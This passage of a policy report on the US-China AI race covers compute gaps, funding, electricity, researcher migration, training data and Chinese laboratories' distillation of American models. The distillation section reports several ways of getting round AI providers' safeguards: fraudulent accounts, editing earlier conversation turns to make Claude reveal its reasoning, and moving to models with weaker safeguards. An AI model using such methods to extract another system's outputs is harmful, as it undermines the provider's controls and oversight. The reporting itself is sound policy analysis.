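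Suppose that the leader has *r* times as much computing power as the follower, that algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year, and that both laboratories' computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower's lag in years is then

$$L = \frac{\ln r}{\ln a + \ln g}$$

The follower is ln 8 / ln 6 years behind, or about 14 months, if it has an eighth of the leader's computing power and neither laboratory's supply grows. If the leader's computing power also grows fourfold each year and the follower keeps its one-eighth share, the lag falls to eight months, because the leader had much less computing power a short time ago.

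| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag if computing power is constant | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 8 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 19 months | 10 months |

These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. They assume that a model's ability depends only on computing power times algorithmic efficiency, that both laboratories use the same share of their computing power for training, and that both get new methods at the same time. The growth rate is also uncertain. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using those rates instead of fourfold growth changes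 the eight-month lag to between eight and nine months.

The row for 3.5 times may be the most relevant, because individual companies train the models. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller advantage than the national one. The resulting lag of five months is close to what CAISI, AISI and Epoch measured in 2026, but the match could be a coincidence, since Chinese laboratories also train on the output of American models.

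The formula also helps explain why the lag hasn't visibly grown as the United States has added chips. Doubling the leader's advantage from eight to 16 times adds less than three months to the lag. The rise in the American share from 72% to 78% would add only about ten days if China's share stayed the same, which is too little for any benchmark to detect.

The weakest assumption is that laboratories share their methods. If American laboratories kept each new method secret for six months, the eight-month lag would become 11 months. Researchers also need chips to discover new methods. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power might make research only 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the number of discoveries. If American laboratories kept those discoveries to themselves, their lead would grow every year even if the ratio of American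 to Chinese chips stayed constant. The number of chips matters more as AI systems do more of the research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more of these systems.

Chinese research has moved towards getting more from fewer chips. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, China put relatively more emphasis on subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. They report an association and don't prove that the controls caused the shift, but a shortage of chips is an obvious reason to study these subjects.

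### How much computing one model needs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years.

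A Chinese company could carry out a training run of that size. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents all trained one model at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. At 25%, which may be more realistic for Huawei's software, they would take about eight weeks. In practice, the campus probably serves many users, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests that a long run on Ascend chips might not finish at all.

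But a laboratory runs many experiments to decide what goes into the final training run, and it also needs chips to serve its users. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

DeepSeek's well-known cost figures are easy to misread. The company reported that training V3 took 2.79 million hours of H800 time, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. It later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. The $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3, and DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and, because the calculation uses a rental price, what the company paid to buy its chips. The figures are good evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but not that somebody with $6 million could have built V3.

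### Money and electricity

A country needs money to keep adding chips. Stanford HAI's survey puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures cover money that investors put into private companies. They exclude what companies such as Alibaba and Microsoft spend on their own data centres, and they largely miss Chinese state funding, which can reach companies through government investment funds, local authorities and state banks.

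The missing state money could be substantial. Chan mentions a new national fund of $138 billion, although it will be spread over many years and several technologies, with robots among its main targets. Including all spending would narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba's three-year plan averages less than $18 billion a year.

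Ostrovsky reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. That may well have been true of DeepSeek, which was backed by a hedge fund. Chan thinks Chinese start-ups in general are short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies take in only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch, so they have less of their own income to spend on the next generation of chips.

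Electricity is the one major AI input in which China is clearly ahead. China generates more than twice as much as the United States and is still adding capacity quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a pair of floating wind turbines, as tall as a 73-storey building, 70 kilometres off the southern coast. American AI companies have been competing for contracts with power suppliers. Miller told Ostrovsky that energy is the AI input in which the United States is least competitive.

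Plentiful electricity partly makes up for inefficient chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. An actual H100 in a standard Nvidia server needs about 1.3 kilowatts, and Nvidia's newer chips need less for the same work. A Chinese operator with enough electricity can accept that waste more easily than an American one waiting for a grid connection.

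Extra electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips, however. At Horinger's efficiency, ten million H100-equivalents would need about 21 gigawatts, nearly the total capacity of the data centres that Everlyn and colleagues counted in China. China could probably build the power stations for that within a few years, but making the chips would take more than 11 years at Huawei's 2026 rate of production.

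## Researchers and engineers

China is much stronger in AI researchers than in chips, and it probably depends on the United States less for researchers than for any other input. About half the authors at the leading AI conference in 2025 earned their first degrees in China, and most of those stayed there to work.

Claims about AI talent rely on four measures: how many graduates a country produces, how many elite researchers come from it, how many work in it, and how many move in or out. The same person can count toward different countries depending on the measure. Yang Zhilin earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. As a doctoral student, Yang counted toward China by origin and toward the United States by workplace. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023 and now counts toward China on both measures.

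Totals are the hardest figures to compare because analysts don't agree on who counts as an AI researcher. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025 and American ones about 40,000, but most of those graduates don't work on AI. zhangxinyue's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, so these figures can't all use the same definition.

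### Authors at one conference

Many studies avoid this problem by treating authors at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference, as a sample of elite researchers. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted authors from the 2018 conference and then built a fuller database. Its 2023 report, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo treats the authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. It counts the country of an author's first degree as their country of origin, then records where they did graduate study and where they work.

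*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), reports a 2019 sample of 675 researchers. The Economist repeated the exercise for 2025 with 600 randomly chosen papers by almost 4,000 authors. Its results appear in *China is winning the AI talent race* and in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The 38% in the last row below, another figure from the 2022 data, comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

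| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | about 35% or more |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | no figure |
| First degree from China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | about 35% |

The 35% figure for authors working in China in 2025 is calculated from City AM's report that nearly 70% of authors with Chinese first degrees were still in China. That group made up 51% of all authors, and 70% of 51% is about 35%. The estimate excludes authors working in China whose first degrees were from elsewhere. Only 37% of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, and the figures for 2022 imply about 60%.

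Most of the rise in China's share of researchers by origin came before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released. Since then the share has grown by just four percentage points, but more of these researchers have stayed in China.

The number of researchers working in the United States can grow even as the American share falls. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number working in America rose by about a third while their share fell from 59% to 42%, and the number working in China nearly quintupled.

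The results also depend on how narrowly analysts define the elite. MacroPolo (2019) found that in 2018 Chinese-born researchers did about 25% of upper-tier research but only about 9% of the most elite work, though the sample was small. In 2022, far more of the top 2% of researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country. If a few hundred exceptional people account for most advances in AI, where they work matters more than the figures in the table.

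### Who stays and who returns

The 2019 sample included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who worked or studied at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to the long-standing rate for Chinese researchers who take doctorates in the United States, about 90% of whom stay long term.

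But Yang was one of the ten. Another returnee founded a start-up, two took leading jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. An American official looking only at the 87% might have seen little to worry about, even though one of the people who left founded Moonshot.

A study of DeepSeek seems to contradict this picture of researchers staying in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to find career records for 201 of the 223 authors credited on the company's first five papers. Of these, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had at some point held an American affiliation. A June 2026 update by Zegart and Johnston for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of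 the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

That 70.3% is not a return rate, because the sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's models, and most of them were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States, which makes their sample much better for estimating how many leave. The DeepSeek study is better evidence on whether a Chinese laboratory can recruit a strong team mostly from people who have never worked or studied abroad, and it clearly shows that one can.

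DeepSeek's most regular contributors are more international than the rest. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The share of authors with some American affiliation also rose, from 24% in the first study to about 30% in the update. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China", which goes well beyond what these data support.

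OpenAlex can also confuse people who share a name, and Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet are often identical. The list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, apparently through mistaken identity. Zegart and Johnston also say that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published profiles place his education and career in China. Such errors mostly add false foreign links, so the true share of wholly Chinese careers is probably higher than 53.5%. If the 85 authors without known affiliations had also never left China, the share would be about 65%.

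An author on an AI paper isn't always a researcher. DeepSeek credited 197 people on its V3 paper, of whom 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 on business and compliance.

### The 89% fall in migration to the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The Next Web instead reported that 80% of the whole decline happened in the last year. The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people in 21 countries through their research, datasets, models and public career records.

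Stanford HAI's headline refers to people moving to the United States, but its chart shows net flow, or arrivals minus departures. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. It can fall sharply even if arrivals don't change. For example, if arrivals stayed at 1,000 while departures rose from 760 to 974, net flow would fall 89%, from 240 to 26.

These values appear to be monthly averages. If so, the United States gained roughly 310 people in 2025, and even at the peak it was gaining under 4,000 a year, less than 2% of the 220,520 it has now. The drop will therefore take years to affect the size of the American workforce, though it could matter sooner if the people who stopped coming were unusually good. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. But Zeki's own 2025 report, which covers about 800,000 people in 115 countries, put arrivals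 and departures about level, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*.

Neither dataset covers China. Someone who leaves California for Beijing may disappear from Zeki's records or still appear to live in California, so the figures are least reliable for moves from the United States to China, the flow that matters most for comparing the two countries.

People are also slow to update their career profiles. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki counts a person in their last known country until a newer record appears, and smooths the results over 12 months. Late updates hide recent moves in both directions, which pushes the latest net flow towards zero, so part of the 80% drop may disappear once people update their profiles.

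### Visas and travel limits

American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States and less comfortable for them to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays from 2018 onwards, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August, President Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

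In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. It applied chiefly to people hired from abroad and exempted most foreign graduates already in the United States. A leading AI company can easily afford the payment for a researcher it wants, but a university or small start-up may not be able to.

These measures seem more likely to reduce recruitment than to drive out established researchers. That fits the evidence so far, since 87 of the 100 stayed through six years of bad relations between the two countries, while a growing share of new Chinese graduates never left China. But better jobs in China could produce the same pattern. A researcher who wants to work at the frontier can now choose from several laboratories there, compared with few options ten years ago.

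Beijing has also restricted travel by AI workers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits may keep secrets and staff in China, but they also cut researchers off from informal conversations with foreign colleagues. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad who fear they won't be able to leave again from returning.

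### Who can train a frontier model

A conference paper is evidence that its authors can do original research, but it is little evidence that they can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run, or judge from small experiments which methods will still work in a very large model. Much of the experience that ByteDance's Zhu credited to the frontier laboratories comes from large training runs, so a shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of experienced staff.

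Universities also account for much of the conference data, while companies build nearly all notable models. In 2025 Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors, ahead of Google, according to AI World figures quoted by KrASIA. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models released by industry that year and one by academia.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of researchers' ability, because they reflect success after the event and miss work that a company keeps secret. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, the American model that DeepSeek built R1 to match. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median OpenAI author had 338. The DeepSeek median has since risen to 681, partly because other researchers cited the company's successful 2025 papers.

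Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories are hard to assign to either country's total, because they reflect the strength of Chinese universities but work for American institutions. The United States also depends on China for researchers, which chip counts don't measure. About a third of the conference authors at American institutions took their first degrees in China. Beijing can't order them home, but a US rule like the June order on Anthropic's Mythos could shut some of a laboratory's best researchers out of their work if it covered the laboratory's own foreign staff.

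Headcount may become a weaker indicator as AI systems do more of the research. Suppose an American laboratory has 1,000 researchers, plus AI systems that do the work of another 250. A Chinese laboratory has 1,500 researchers but far fewer chips, so its AI systems do the work of about 70. Counting both people and AI systems, the Chinese laboratory has the equivalent of 1,570 researchers and the American laboratory 1,250. If the AI systems in both laboratories become ten times as productive, the American laboratory leads by 3,500 to 2,200.

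This assumes that AI can replace researchers one for one, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic's internal model found its fast method for 3-SAT without human input, but that problem was well defined and a computer could check the answer. Choosing what to try in the next frontier model is much less well defined. If people still have to make those choices, a few researchers with very good judgement could become more valuable as AI takes over routine work, even as the total number of researchers matters less.

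## Training data and the use of American models' answers

People who think China has a lasting advantage in AI often point to data. China has 1.4 billion people who use their phones to pay, shop and travel, and a government that keeps extensive records on them. In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia.

That argument suited the AI of 2018 better than today's frontier models. Companies then competed largely to build systems that recognise faces or recommend products, which learn from records of people and their behaviour. A frontier model in 2026 learns mostly from text, code and worked solutions to hard problems. China has no obvious advantage in these, and its laboratories get some of the worked solutions from American models.

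### Which kinds of data China has

More than 40% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from when collecting training data, is in English, and only around 5% is in Chinese. A lot of Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't reach it. But Chinese laboratories can train on English pages too, so the shortage of Chinese text puts them at little disadvantage.

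Censorship also removes some text. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers should not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes some political material. This probably matters little for mathematics or programming, but it does create extra work. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

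In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) judges that the United States leads in large, high-quality training data but that China is catching up quickly. The figures behind this are a poor comparison because they count different kinds of data. Nvidia's Cosmos model used 9,000 trillion tokens from video, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 36 trillion, mainly from text. Luong acknowledges that Cosmos is an outlier.

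China probably has an advantage in personal data, which has helped some companies. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese facial-recognition firms developed more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them more surveillance footage. But street footage and shopping records are almost useless for training a language model to fix programs or prove theorems.

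China has a better case when it comes to data from factories and robots. Luong thinks cheap open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI widely, and that this produces specialised data which American companies can't easily copy and chip controls do little to restrict. Beijing lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Chan says local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Such data should help China more with robots than with frontier language models. Even in robotics, it may not be enough, since Chan says American companies have the best robot models and are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving software.

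Laboratories learn from conversations with users what people want and where their models fail. ByteDance collects many of these conversations through its chatbot Doubao, but American companies also have huge audiences. Long programming sessions are probably more useful than short chats, because they record a whole task with its mistakes and corrections. Publishing a model's weights doesn't help its developer collect conversations. If a firm in Japan runs a Chinese model on its own machines, for example, the developer doesn't see how the firm uses it.

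Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, which attracted developers from abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Xiaomi of saving these developers' sessions and running them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects that this was the purpose of the trial.

For frontier models, the most valuable data may be purpose-built practice tasks. Each task has a problem, a simulated workspace and a way of checking the result. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model tries each task many times and developers reward the attempts that succeed. A large population is little help in producing these tasks. A laboratory needs engineers to build them, money to buy them, or a strong model to write them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop practice environments, and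 that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers send many questions or tasks to a strong model, the teacher. They discard answers that are wrong or badly written, often after running tests or having another model grade them. They then train a weaker model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, needs fuller access to the teacher. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the teacher gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it *q*(*x*), training adjusts the student to reduce

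$$-\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities learns which token was most likely and which others were plausible. Customers of a closed model normally see only the token *y* that the teacher chose, so they can only train the student to give that token a higher probability, by reducing −log *q*(*y*), and the student learns less from each answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, therefore treats most of what people now call distillation as a form of synthetic data.

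In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They could then reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

Reuters found this project when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. But most of the published examples involve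 small student models or teacher models that were old by 2026, so they are weaker evidence about how Chinese laboratories train their flagship models. Companies have little reason to describe that training in full.

Distillers especially want the reasoning that a teacher model writes before it answers. American companies now hide or summarise much of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran to see how much this matters. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student failed about 44% more tasks but still did fairly well, so hiding the reasoning weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it.

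### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

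Anthropic's later figures are much higher. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
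| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

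The periods differ so much in length that comparing the totals can be misleading. Alibaba's total is 12 times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks, more than half Alibaba's daily average.

These are large amounts of data for post-training. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he assessed the February figures in Interconnects. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an American open model. Alibaba could have thrown away 98% of its exchanges and still had more than that. (Some of them served other purposes, such as help with engineering.)

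The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September. They call distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Some details of the agencies' account don't fit the timeline. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but most of the models they list couldn't have helped the original R1 catch up. They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's answers could have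 improved the later stages of post-training but hardly the base model.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own models'. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at such a time couldn't be sure which model had answered. CAISI avoids this problem by running downloaded models on its own servers.

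China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

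The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic agrees that laboratories routinely distil their own models. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. AsiaOne reported that at a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

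Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. Still, OpenAI and the US government make similar accusations, and Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers. Chinese developers almost certainly train models on American models' answers, though it is much less clear how far behind they would be without those answers.

### The main reason, or one of several?

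A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are strong, their strength is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed. Anthropic, which supports those controls, made this argument in February. Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

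The White House has made a more limited claim. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he added that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

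Lambert doubts that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is crucial to Chinese post-training. Its benefits are uneven, and it sometimes makes the student model worse. Reinforcement learning limits the benefits further, because a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, despite their shortage of chips.

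He was writing in February, when Anthropic had attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, an amount he considered negligible. The later figures weaken his argument about scale. His argument about reinforcement learning still applies, though less strongly if Chinese laboratories also use Claude to write practice tasks and grade attempts.

Zhu says ByteDance refuses to distil, and neither Anthropic nor the three US agencies named the company. Yet it had the top-rated Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, only 39 points behind the American leader. This suggests that a Chinese laboratory can get close to the best American models on ordinary requests without distilling, at least if it has ByteDance's money and users. But Arena is a weak test of the long coding and agent tasks that distillers target most.

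The evidence suggests that distillation has been a substantial shortcut for Chinese laboratories but doesn't fully explain their progress. It also partly substitutes for chips, because a laboratory that can't buy enough processors can pay for answers produced on someone else's.

### Z.ai's late GLM-5.5

The best way to measure the effect of training on American models' answers would be to train the same flagship model twice, once with those answers and once without. No laboratory has published such a test, but new safeguards at American companies have created a rough natural experiment.

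According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on 31 August the company began preventing customers with new accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

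A 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies together in February, while a 99% cut would leave only 1.5 million. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. The safeguards tightened in the months before the planned release, which is consistent with this account. If the source is right, Z.ai relied on American models' answers enough that losing some of them helped delay a flagship model.

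But the delay has other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as Z.ai's existing base model, and a company's first training run at a new size can easily take longer than planned. The chip rule of 19 November came too late to explain much of a missed November release, though the same source said the rule could push the launch into 2027. The claim about safeguards comes from one anonymous person, and nobody knows when Z.ai would have finished without the safeguards.

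Chinese labs can also still get answers from American models. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Anthropic says that Z.ai's staff had earlier given up on Fable and switched to models with weaker safeguards. The delay can therefore show what happens when answers become harder to get, but not what would happen if they became unavailable.

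GLM-5.5's quality will be better evidence of how much Z.ai depends on American models' answers than its release date. If the model comes out a few months late and performs well, the answers were mostly saving Z.ai time. If it is weak in coding and reasoning, that would suggest a deeper dependence. The release of GLM-5.4 in November shows that Z.ai could still improve its products, although it may have trained that model partly on answers it had collected earlier.

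### Chinese methods that others have adopted

Distillation can't explain everything Chinese laboratories do, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developers designed it. Luong credits Chinese companies with advances that are now industry standards, such as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and step-by-step reasoning. Both examples are weak evidence of originality. Luong says DeepSeek popularised large mixture-of-experts models among open developers but didn't invent the design, and OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, before DeepSeek released R1.

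DeepSeek's method for reinforcement learning is a stronger example. Many earlier systems trained a second large model to estimate how well the first was doing. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward *r* is compared with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

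If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores. Researchers in many countries, including the United States, have used GRPO or variants of it.

Chinese laboratories have also reduced the computation needed to handle long texts. In the standard design, a model compares each token with every token before it, which means about five billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 most relevant ones would take about 200 million comparisons, plus the computation needed to choose those tokens. Chan reports that DeepSeek developed a method of this general kind, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and that Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot instead mixes in layers whose computation grows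 only in proportion to the length of the text.

These are real contributions, but they don't show that China is ahead in methods. Other Chinese companies have most clearly adopted the new designs, and closed American laboratories rarely publish enough to show whether they use them or have better ones. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, so American laboratories can use them with a much larger supply of chips. The work also isn't always fully independent, since Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude in its research on model design.

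### Whether a follower can overtake

A student model can do better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If developers give it the same problem four times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87%. They can then train the student only on the correct answers. They can also combine the strengths of several teachers, then improve the student further through reinforcement learning.

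Lambert notes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. Lambert thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model could pass the American frontier in a similar way.

Staying ahead would be much harder, because once a student model is better than every available teacher, the teachers' answers are less useful for training it, and its developers need good methods, practice tasks and computing power of their own. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

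A laboratory that distills another's model also has to wait until that model is available. American laboratories can train their next models on answers from internal models that outsiders cannot query. If American laboratories keep more of their best models internal, Chinese laboratories will have to train on answers from older models or do more of the work themselves. They have the researchers and many of the methods, but they would have to produce more of their training data on their own scarce chips.

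## Use of AI in the economy and the armed forces

According to official figures, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by mid-2026. To pass the conversion test, however, China must also use AI to become richer, strengthen its armed forces or increase its influence abroad.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding argues that technology shifts power between countries mainly through diffusion. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. According to the older "leading sector" theory, a country instead rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

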